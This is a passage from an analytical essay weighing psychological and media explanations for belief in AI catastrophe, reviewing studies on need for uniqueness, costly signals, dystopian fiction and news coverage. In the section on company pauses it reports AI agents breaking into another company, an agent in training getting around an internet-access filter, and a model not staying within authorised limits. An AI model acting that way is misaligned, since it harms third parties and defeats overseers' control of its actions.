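Boyer and Parren suspect that serious threats would have at least as strong an effect, provided people believe them. Readers in the experiments had no reason to doubt that a washing machine might damage delicate fabrics, but someone who finds the idea of human extinction from AI absurd may think less of a person who predicts it. The experiments also do not test the second half of Pinker's claim, which concerns why people give warnings. A doctor who warns a patient about smoking may look more competent for it, but she rarely does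 it for that reason.

### Wanting to be different

Researchers use questionnaires to measure the *need for uniqueness*, the wish to be different from others and to be seen that way. They have mostly studied how it relates to belief in conspiracy theories. In *Too special to be duped* (2017), Roland Imhoff and Pia Lamberty proposed that such beliefs let people stand out from a majority they see as gullible. In the first study, according to the British Psychological Society, 238 Americans said how important it was to them to be distinctive and which of 99 conspiracy theories they believed. Across three studies, Imhoff and Lamberty found a "modest but robust" association between the need for uniqueness and belief in conspiracy theories, and they claimed only that this need is a small part of why people believe them.

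Their third study was an experiment. They invented a conspiracy theory about dangerous smoke alarms and told some people that most of the population believed it, and others that only a minority did. People already inclined to see conspiracies found the theory more convincing when they thought only a minority believed it.

In the same year, Anthony Lantian and three colleagues reported that people who believed more conspiracy theories thought they had rarer information than others did. When the researchers tried to strengthen some participants' need for uniqueness, those participants became slightly more inclined to see a conspiracy. Both projects had more than 1,000 participants, according to PsyPost. Lantian suggested that the result might differ in countries such as South Korea, where he thinks people value conformity more than uniqueness.

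Later evidence is weaker. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies of conspiracy belief with a total of 137,406 participants. The average correlation with the need for uniqueness was 0.18, which means the trait accounted for about 3 per cent of the differences in belief. After Biddlestone and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results more readily than dull ones, the correlation fell to 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.17. Such corrections are unreliable when studies differ as much as these did, so the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.18.

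Research on the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't settle the matter. *The usual suspects* found only a low positive correlation between the need for uniqueness and belief in specific conspiracy theories, and the effect of uniqueness became impossible to interpret once the analysis included other traits such as narcissism. *The relation of individual and collective narcissism and belief in COVID-19 conspiracy* found that people with a grandiose view of themselves were more likely to believe the theories only if they also had a strong need for uniqueness. Biddlestone and colleagues found that belief was, on average, more strongly associated with narcissism than with the need for uniqueness, and more strongly still with seeing the world as a dangerous place, which has nothing to do with status.

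Belief in conspiracy theories is also a poor proxy for belief in AI doom. A conspiracy theory is a claim that people have secretly plotted to do harm. The main argument of those who warn about AI is that machines might do what nobody intended, which involves no plotters, although Andreessen calls the fear of AI "a conspiracy theory about math and code". The people who make this argument publish their evidence and include some of the most cited scientists in the field. Conspiracy theories appeal to people partly by offering knowledge that the authorities hide, whereas the heads of several AI companies state the danger openly. The claim that those companies invented the danger to sell their products is closer to a conspiracy theory, so a strong need for uniqueness might lead people to believe that instead.

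No published study appears to measure the need for uniqueness, or any wish for status, and belief in AI catastrophe in the same people. Researchers could easily adapt Imhoff and Lamberty's third study by telling some participants that 15 per cent of experts expect a catastrophe and others that 85 per cent do. Most people would probably find the larger group more convincing, but those with a strong need for uniqueness should be less impressed by it, and some might even prefer the minority's view.

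### Wanting everything to burn

Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux (2023) proposed that some people who crave status but feel shut out of society want the whole social order to collapse, hoping to rank higher afterwards. They called this the *need for chaos*. To measure it, they asked people, for example, whether they fantasised about a natural disaster killing most of humanity so that a small group could start again. Across eight studies of Americans, high scorers were more willing to share hostile political rumours, and party loyalty did not explain the result.

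The need for chaos poorly describes the people who warn of AI catastrophe. They ask governments for safety rules and international agreements, which someone who wanted to destroy society would have little reason to do. It might explain why some people spread lurid predictions online, or cheer at the thought of machines taking over. But Petersen and his colleagues mainly measured people's willingness to share rumours, which people can do without believing them.

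### When everyone agrees, and when they laugh

A belief can't make people stand out if everyone around them holds it. Nearly half of American adults told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, so a wish to be different can't explain much of the public's concern. If that wish played a large part, the people who feel it most should have lost interest in the idea as concern spread. No one seems to have followed the same people for long enough to check whether they did.

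The prediction is weaker for warners, because people compare themselves with those nearby. A man can be the only person in his village who worries about AI, even if millions worry elsewhere. In a group where everyone worries, someone can still stand out by putting the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent when his friends say 20, or by saying he was already worried in 2005. The wish to stand out can also produce doubters, such as a guest who calls the risk nonsense at a San Francisco party where most people expect disaster.

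People who voice alarm about AI can also lose others' respect. Altman said his friends talked about the end of the world when drunk, and Techdirt suggests that they drink less. Its definition of an "AI doomer" includes having watched or read too much science fiction. It also quotes LeCun, who called the movement almost indistinguishable from "an apocalyptic religion". Anyone who wants the respect of LeCun's admirers therefore has a reason not to talk about extinction.

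In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists had tended to understate several effects of warming, partly because their profession values restraint and they feared looking alarmist. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". If AI researchers feel the same pressure, some may be more worried in private than they admit. The rewards Pinker describes are for commentators, who write for the public, and may be reversed for researchers, whose colleagues review their papers.

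Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about AI in the early 2000s, when few academics took the subject seriously and hardly any newspapers covered it, so the wide attention he receives today can't explain why he started. A small circle of admirers may have encouraged him, but he could have found admirers for many other ideas.

### Belief, display and make-believe

People who talk about the end of the world may believe what they say, or say it for effect. Levy suggests a third possibility, that they are engaged in make-believe, like viewers absorbed in a story. His example is *Ancient Aliens*, a television series about extraterrestrials who supposedly visited early civilisations. He suspects that some viewers became so absorbed that they might have told a pollster they believed its claims when they didn't really. He thinks some people enjoy talk of p(doom) in the same way.

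Levy suggests two ways to tell the difference, starting with the evidence people accept. In his view, someone who concludes that aliens built the pyramids because he can't see how humans did it doesn't much care whether it is true. That doesn't seem to follow, since people can sincerely believe things for bad reasons. A patient may trust a useless remedy because her neighbour recovered after taking it. So even if Pinker is right that people who warn of AI catastrophe rely on long chains of speculation, that need not cast doubt on their sincerity.

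Levy also tests belief by looking at behaviour. The Millerites, an American religious movement, expected Christ to return in 1843 or 1844. Thousands were associated with the movement, but Levy notes that there are only a few reports, mostly anecdotal, of members abandoning their businesses. He infers that most Millerites were not fully convinced.

The test works only if the belief would change what people do. Someone who is certain that the world will end within ten years should borrow as much as she can and spend it, but someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent should still see a 90 per cent chance of having to repay the loan. Critics who notice that someone warning of catastrophe pays into a pension have therefore found an inconsistency only if that person thinks catastrophe is very likely.

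Yudkowsky has accepted a small test of this kind. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by the start of 2030. The bet shows that he was willing to put his prediction in writing, but $200 is too little to show how firmly he believes it.

Survey researchers have found ways to detect answers that people give to support their side rather than to say what they believe. In January 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at the inaugurations of Barack Obama and Donald Trump and asked which contained more people. The crowd in the Trump photograph was plainly smaller, but about 15 per cent of Trump's voters chose it, compared with 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's. Because the answer was visible, at least some of those Trump voters must have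 been showing support for their side. John Bullock and colleagues offered small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' answers shrank by more than half.

Display doesn't explain every belief people profess, though. Adam Berinsky examined whether Americans who endorsed political rumours, such as the claim that Obama was a Muslim, did so for show, and concluded in 2018 that most of them meant what they said.

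Some poll answers express neither belief nor loyalty. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported that 12 per cent of adults under 30 in an opt-in online poll claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. They were presumably joking or clicking at random. Opt-in polls about AI may contain similar answers, which would inflate the apparent share of people who expect extinction, especially when that share is small.

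Researchers can't pay people for the right answer about extinction, since nobody could collect the money if the answer were yes. They could instead ask the same people once in private and once in front of friends. Answers should change only among people who say what their friends want to hear rather than what they believe.

### What the companies gave up

A *costly signal* is an act that shows sincerity because it requires a sacrifice that someone who didn't mean it wouldn't make. Several AI companies slowed parts of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, which gives some idea of how much they are willing to give up because of the risks they warn about.

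OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Axios reported in August. It announced a wider pause in September, when an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses delayed work in a fast-moving market, so the companies probably took the incidents seriously. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and Axios reported in September that a US senator had opened an inquiry into the break-in. Even a firm that cared only about lawsuits and regulators would have had good reason to pause. The pauses are therefore better evidence that OpenAI feared another incident than that anyone there expects extinction.

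OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A cautious company would give up the sales to avoid the danger, but a less principled one might also hold back an agent that exceeds its instructions, because customers would complain. Critics who see the warnings as advertising can point out that "too dangerous to release" makes a product sound powerful, and that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at the time. Some critics said much the same in 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 over possible misuse, then released it in full nine months later. However, investors usually dislike delays, and OpenAI still had an earlier Astra model to sell. If it keeps GPT-6.1 Astra off the market long after the publicity has faded,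 the advertising explanation will look weaker.

Anthropic's conduct fits Newport's complaint most closely. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Ten days later the company launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, according to Reuters. Semafor reported that in February the company had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and kept the option to continue if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

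A company in this position may believe the danger is real and think its own withdrawal would make things worse. Newport would leave out this possibility and say that the company either doesn't believe its warnings or is behaving monstrously. Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if her company keeps building AI and at 25 per cent if it quits and leaves the work to less careful rivals. She can sincerely believe both figures and keep building. She also has a strong financial reason to believe that quitting would raise the risk, and her decision to continue isn't evidence that it would.

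A reader who commented on Newport's article suggested that a company can believe in a danger and still put profit first, as fossil fuel companies did when they kept selling products they knew in the 1970s were dangerous. Another reader replied that those companies hid the danger, whereas AI companies publicise it. This difference makes marketing a more plausible motive for the AI companies' statements, but it doesn't justify Newport's inference that a company that keeps building AI can't believe in the danger.

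### What employees gave up

Employees who resign provide better evidence of sincere belief than companies do, because the money they give up is their own. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He kept the shares because OpenAI gave up its claim to them after a public outcry, but he couldn't have known that would happen when he refused. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, or become fully his.

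Such a sacrifice is weaker evidence of sincere belief if the person gets something in return. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in shares by resigning in protest, but would gain publicity and job offers worth perhaps $500,000. He would be $1.5 million worse off, so he would resign only if he believed in the danger and thought a clear conscience was worth that much. If the shares were worth only $300,000, he could come out ahead by resigning even if he didn't believe in the danger, so his resignation would be little evidence that he did.

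Kokotajlo's refusal looks strong by this measure, because he expected to lose most of what he owned and could not count on becoming famous. Coxon's case is harder to judge without knowing what his shares were worth. His resignation made international news, which would have pleased someone who wanted prestige. Employees also leave because they are exhausted, dislike their managers or already have enough money, and some of them may then say they left on principle.

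Staying at an AI company doesn't prove that someone's warnings about AI are insincere. Hubinger works at Anthropic despite his own warning, and he may think he can do more about the danger there than from outside. For someone who believes this, resigning would be wrong even if they lost nothing by it.

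## Dystopian fiction

A sincere belief that AI will end in catastrophe can still come from a film. Cinema audiences have seen machines kill people since at least 1968, when the computer HAL killed astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military system called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity, and in *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people captive in a simulated world. Critics often use such films to explain why people fear AI. Researchers have tested whether people who watch more of them are more afraid, but they have mostly asked the general public about AI as a whole, and few have asked about human extinction.

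### How a story could change a belief

The oldest theory is *cultivation*, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed from the late 1960s. He proposed that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television shows it. In *first-order cultivation*, viewing changes their estimates of facts, such as how many people are victims of violent crime each year. In *second-order cultivation*, it changes their attitudes, such as how far they trust strangers. A viewer who raises her estimate of the chance that machines will take over shows a first-order effect, while one who comes to dislike AI without changing any estimate shows a second-order effect. In 2021 Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan combined five decades of cultivation studies and found an average correlation of about 0.1, so viewing accounted for roughly 1 per cent of the differences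 in people's answers.

A single story may also persuade people who become absorbed in it, a state psychologists call *narrative transportation*. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping centre. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs that fitted the story, for example that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. It made little difference whether the researchers presented the story as fact or fiction. Far-fetched settings may weaken a story's influence, though. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments by David Rapp and others in which people used information from fantasy stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from more ordinary stories.

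Fiction can also supply a ready-made scenario without convincing anyone that it will happen. Someone who wants to describe a dangerous AI can say "Skynet" without working out how a machine might harm people. Obozintsev, who studied what students wrote about AI, concluded that killer robots in entertainment give audiences a foundation for understanding the technology.

If a survey finds that people who watch more dystopian films are more afraid of AI, the films may not be the cause. People choose media that match what they already think or like (*selective exposure*), so someone who distrusts machines may seek out films in which machines go wrong. A third factor may also cause both the viewing and the fear. In 1979 Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found that people in Toronto who watched more television were more afraid of crime, but also tended to live in areas with more crime. Once the researchers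 accounted for local crime rates, the overall relationship disappeared.

Selective exposure can hide a real effect of dystopian fiction on its viewers, as well as create the appearance of one. If technology enthusiasts watch most of the science fiction, a film could make each of them a little more worried about AI and still leave them less worried than everyone else.

### Viewers compared with non-viewers

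Americans who watch a lot of science fiction do not seem to think worse of AI than those who watch little. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again that autumn. They asked whether people supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favour). How much science fiction people watched was unrelated to their score in March and did not predict how that score changed by the autumn.

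Questioning the same people twice is better than questioning them once because researchers can account for viewers' earlier opinions. But many fans had probably seen the classic films long before March 2020, so their first answers would already reflect any effect of those films.

Respondents also gave the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, such as Skynet or the film *I, Robot*, and 56 people (3 per cent) mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention science fiction but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. People who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else.

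Viewing did make a difference when combined with other habits. The table shows the scores Brewer and colleagues' statistical model predicted for the autumn.

| Other habit | Support for AI among people who don't watch science fiction | Support among regular viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
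| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Brewer and colleagues suggest that technology news, which was mostly favourable at the time, made fans see the frightening films as exaggerated. They think conversation may have had the opposite effect because menacing machines are more fun to talk about than helpful ones. These are guesses, since the researchers didn't record what people read or said. The combinations explained less than an additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

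Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked a question closer to belief in AI catastrophe. In spring 2020 they gave 1,222 Americans a list of things AI might be able to do, and 228 (19 per cent) ticked "take over the world". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to tick it than people who didn't.

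Nader and colleagues also asked whether entertainment shows AI realistically. Of the 455 people who thought it did, 108 (24 per cent) believed AI could take over the world, compared with 33 of the 175 (19 per cent) who thought it did not. They report this difference as statistically significant, but a five-point gap between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

People who found AI on screen realistic were more optimistic about AI. Among respondents who called themselves either optimistic or pessimistic, 83 per cent of those who found it realistic were optimistic, compared with 64 per cent of those who found it unrealistic. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that believing the films makes people afraid. Part of the reason may be that "AI in entertainment" covers friendly machines as well as hostile ones. When respondents chose the images that came to mind, 647 picked helpful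 robots and 527 picked killer robots.

Science fiction fans may support a technology that fiction often makes look frightening. Episodes of the series *Black Mirror* have shown people imprisoning and torturing human minds stored on computers. Yet in an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing technology to upload minds. They were also more supportive of making other planets habitable, particularly if they felt immersed in what they watched. The survey questioned people only once, so they may have watched science fiction because they were already enthusiastic about futuristic technology.

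Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply first- and second-order cultivation to artificial general intelligence in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*. They examine how exposure to AI in news and entertainment is associated with people's estimates of how AI will develop. Measuring both is useful because people who enjoy films about AI may also read news about it, so a study that measured only film viewing might attribute the effect of the news to the films. But selective exposure could still produce such an association.

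Media use is only one of several possible influences on opinion. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* uses a survey of 981 American adults to compare media use with trust, knowledge and ways of coping with a perceived threat. Trust was the strongest predictor of what people thought of AI.

### What experiments found

Selective exposure can't explain a result if researchers decide at random who sees what. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran an experiment on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of exploiting fears from films.

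Young and Carpenter describe the experiment on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons and about which popular films and series they had seen. They tested whether people's answers changed when the survey called the weapons "killer robots", or when it asked the film questions first to bring science fiction to mind. Neither made a significant difference in the sample as a whole.

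People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. The link between viewing and opposition could be due to selective exposure, since respondents had chosen what they watched. The effect of question order is better evidence, and it suggests that reminding fans of science fiction can change the answer they give a few minutes later. However, it appeared only among the most avid viewers, which makes it more likely to be due to chance than an effect across the whole sample. When respondents explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill.

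Pictures from films may strengthen the message they accompany. In a 2021 experiment that Brewer and colleagues summarise, James Bingaman and others paired pictures of AI with descriptions of it. Support for AI was lowest when people saw a menacing machine such as Skynet with a description of AI as a danger. It was highest when they saw a friendly robot with a description of AI as progress.

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either the whole of *Robot and Frank*, a film in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his robot carer, or a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what a humanlike service robot could do, by one point on a five-point scale, but they were only 0.16 points more willing to use one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results were almost the same two weeks later.

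The film therefore gave students a clearer picture of the technology without measurably changing how many of them wanted it. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a half-point change in willingness to use robots. It did find an indirect path, in which students with a clearer picture felt that robots fitted their own lives better and were more willing to use them. Appel and colleagues accept that a film about a dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect.

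Dystopian stories can change at least one political attitude. In 2018 Calvert Jones and Celia Paris reported experiments in which some participants read and watched extracts from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, whose young heroes fight oppressive governments. These participants were about eight percentage points more likely than those shown no extracts to say that acts such as violent protest or armed rebellion could be justified. Violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* action films did not have the same effect, so the violence alone was probably not the cause.

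People changed their views of what was right, but not necessarily of how likely tyranny was. A film about a rogue AI might likewise make viewers more willing to support a ban without raising their p(doom). To test the critics' claim, researchers could randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator* or an unrelated thriller, then ask both groups how likely they think extinction from AI is, once after the film and again a month later.

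### Imagining a future and expecting it

People may easily imagine a disaster without expecting it. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics and anyone who worked in IT, to get the views of non-experts. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

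The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, and a very good one, whether or not it was likely. They asked separately what the student thought would really happen. This distinguishes *imagination*, what a person can picture and describe, from *expectation*, what the person thinks is likely. Films may have made killer robots easy to picture without convincing people that they are likely.

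The students found it easy to describe bad futures, such as wars against robots, dictatorships run by machines, and people with nothing useful left to do. About a third used a film as shorthand, including one whose whole answer was "Like the Matrix!"

They were much vaguer about good futures. They imagined whole new societies when describing bad futures, but their good ones were mostly the present with improvements such as better healthcare and education, or robots that would do the washing-up. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures.

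The students expected milder outcomes than the ones they had imagined. Most thought science fiction exaggerated problems that could be real, while only two considered it highly realistic and six entirely unrealistic. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, and thought it more likely that robots would make everyday life easier. A few disliked the films' negativity so much that they became more positive about AI.

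The students didn't think the futures they could picture most easily were the most likely, which contradicts the simplest version of the availability heuristic. But some may have been embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they believed a film plot. Films may also have made a robot uprising seem more likely than it otherwise would, even to students who consider it unlikely.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Many knew the plots from jokes, the internet or friends. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." But mentioning a film is weak evidence of influence, because people can also use films to explain ideas they got elsewhere.

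The students in the later interviews relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought that the chatbots' fluency made the films more believable, while others thought that using chatbots showed how exaggerated the films were. The two rounds involved different students, which may explain some of the change.

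The interviews are stronger evidence of the imagination gap than of its cause. Bad futures may be easier to describe on any subject, because one failure is enough for a disaster, while a good society needs many things to go right. Researchers could test this by asking people to imagine the best and worst futures for a technology that rarely appears in films, such as batteries. If the gap were just as wide, fiction would be a poor explanation. The sample was also small, young and educated, so it can't show how common the gap is in Hungary or anywhere else.

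Fiction may also make people too calm. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like a film, although their interviews did not test this. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, almost all the experts said that superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) belonged more to fiction than to reality. They may have had good technical reasons, but resemblance to fiction is not a good reason to doubt that a technology is possible. Jules Verne, for example, published a novel about a journey to the moon in 1865, about a century before astronauts went there.

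### How much of the public's fear films could explain

Even a strong effect on heavy viewers would explain little of the public's concern. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of the public watch a lot of dystopian fiction and that 60 per cent of them worry about AI, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. If fiction caused the whole 20-point difference, it would raise the national figure from 40 to 42 per cent. If half the difference came from selective exposure instead, fiction would add only one percentage point.

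Films may affect even people who never watch them, like the student who hadn't seen *The Terminator*. This is a serious objection to most of the surveys, which compare heavy viewers with non-viewers. If films had made everybody 20 points more worried, both groups would give the same answers and the comparison would show no effect.

Films like *The Terminator* (1984) have been around for decades, but the share of Americans who name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction has grown several-fold since late 2022, so something newer must have caused most of that rise. Films may still have affected what people pictured when they heard the news. The evidence that fiction supplies images and vocabulary is much stronger than the evidence that it makes people think a catastrophe is likely.

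### Films and the people who warn

None of these studies examined people who warn of AI catastrophe, so critics who say films misled those people are relying on evidence about others. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* notes that technical papers occasionally cite Skynet as a negative vision of AI. The researchers who cite it evidently know the film, but they could have chosen the example because readers would recognise it.

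The warners' main argument also differs from the usual film plot in that it doesn't require an AI to attack humanity deliberately, as Skynet does. One participant in the discussion groups that Nader and colleagues held before their survey thought an AI doomsday was realistic but nothing like the ones in films. This person expected a system "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" to destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

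Fiction may explain why some people became interested in AI, including some who doubt that it is dangerous. LeCun, who dismisses the danger, has said that as a boy he was fascinated by *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer murders most of the crew. Researchers could ask specialists on both sides what they watched and read when they were young. If both groups grew up on the same films, those films can't explain why they disagree.

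## News coverage and public warnings

News coverage is more likely than old films to explain why more Americans now name AI as a possible cause of extinction, since journalists have written far more about AI in recent years. Researchers who counted the articles found that very little of this coverage was about doom, at least until late 2024, though critics who blame the media often assume that most of it is.

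### How much AI news is about extinction

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI and to assign each one to one or more categories of harm.

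| Kind of harm | Share of articles that reported harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs or election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal, such as privacy violations or discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying on AI too much | 14.2% |
| Dangerous content, such as sexual images of real people | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential danger therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles, or one in every 36 in the collection. The category also included AI causing wars or cyber conflicts, so human extinction itself must have appeared in fewer articles than that.

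These figures are approximate. The researchers checked 1,060 of the harms by hand and found that the language model had put about 15 per cent of them in a plainly wrong category. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls. And a count of articles doesn't measure how many people read each one, so a single front-page story about extinction may reach more people than a hundred reports on copyright.

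Coverage was calmer still before ChatGPT. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future* (2026) describes a study of three leading American newspapers in the year before generative AI's breakthrough. The newspapers seldom mentioned superintelligence, and usually treated it as unrealistic or exaggerated when they did. Articles that quoted only a company representative about the company's own product tended to be more positive about AI. That doesn't suggest companies were using the press to spread fear then, though their message may have changed since.

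Fear of losing control of AI is older than ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who analyzed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about loss of control, alongside hope that AI would improve healthcare.

None of these studies covers 2026, when AI agents broke into a real company and researchers resigned in protest. The share of articles about existential danger may be much higher now.

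### Gloomy news in general

North American news about AI is more negative than AI news elsewhere, but so is North American news about other subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to analyse 12,924 articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33 per cent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. In the same North American outlets, 41 per cent of articles not mainly about AI were negative, so their coverage of AI was somewhat less negative than their coverage of other subjects.

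The comparison articles came from a search for "AI", which also returned passing mentions and false matches such as "Air India", so they weren't a random sample of the news. Still, the result suggests that an American reader's gloomy impression of AI comes in large part from the general tone of American journalism. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to convey a cautionary lesson about AI, but the gap fell to 5 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for how negative the articles were.

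Political leaning made a modest difference. In the 27-country collection, 9.1 per cent of articles about AI's harms in right-leaning outlets mentioned existential danger, compared with 6.8 per cent in left-leaning ones. The same three researchers looked more closely at American outlets in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). When writing about unsafe AI, left-leaning outlets tended to describe systems that didn't work reliably, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that could wipe out humanity or escape its control. But right-leaning outlets wrote most often about AI's misuse, including claims that the government would use it to promote left-wing views.

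### What catastrophe headlines do to readers

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses and then ran three experiments with 10,800 participants. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants read five items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none.

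| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

Catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about that much if a quarter of readers moved up one point and the rest didn't change their ratings. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, but ratings on it rose by only 0.31 points, which could have been due to chance.

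The "capability" question asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone may think AI could kill everyone without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi recognized this problem and asked separately about likelihood in the later experiments, but the consistent effect they report is on capability, which is weaker evidence than a rise in readers' p(doom) would be.

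The experiments were mainly meant to test the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. In the first, catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, people who had read catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. Present harms remained the bigger worry even for people who had read catastrophe headlines.

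The experiments found no consistent sign that these headlines distract readers. The headlines could still distract editors, who have limited space, or legislators, who have limited time, but the experiments didn't test either group. Participants read the headlines and answered questions in the same session, so the results don't show how long any effect lasts.

### Which warnings make people act

A warning can change someone's opinion without leading them to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would best motivate people to sign a petition or contact a politician (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least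 compelling.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, ranking last or second to last in most groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks messages against each other. If all 18 had been highly persuasive, one theme would still have come last. The researchers also did not count how many people signed anything. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can greatly lower a theme's average, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health.

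Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced, but their message test measured none of these. People may simply have thought they were more likely to lose their jobs than to die in an AI catastrophe.

The researchers are campaigners who take extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation. They had no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last, which makes the ranking more credible. The ranking also counts against the idea that the public is strongly drawn to predictions of doom.

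### Wording and content

Some critics think that journalists make AI seem more capable or more threatening by describing it in human terms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 718 Americans. Participants answered questions before and after reading several pages about AI, written either with or without human terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two wordings.

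Another 97 people read extracts from articles about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI to nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. The results were inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to belief in doom.

The shift in views of AI's effect on society is the more convincing of the two, because participants answered the same question both times. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after to avoid repetition. Readers may have seemed less confident in testing partly because the later questions were more likely to prompt doubt. The researchers also compared this group's answers only with its own earlier ones, not with those of people who had read something neutral.

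### The Harvard book talk

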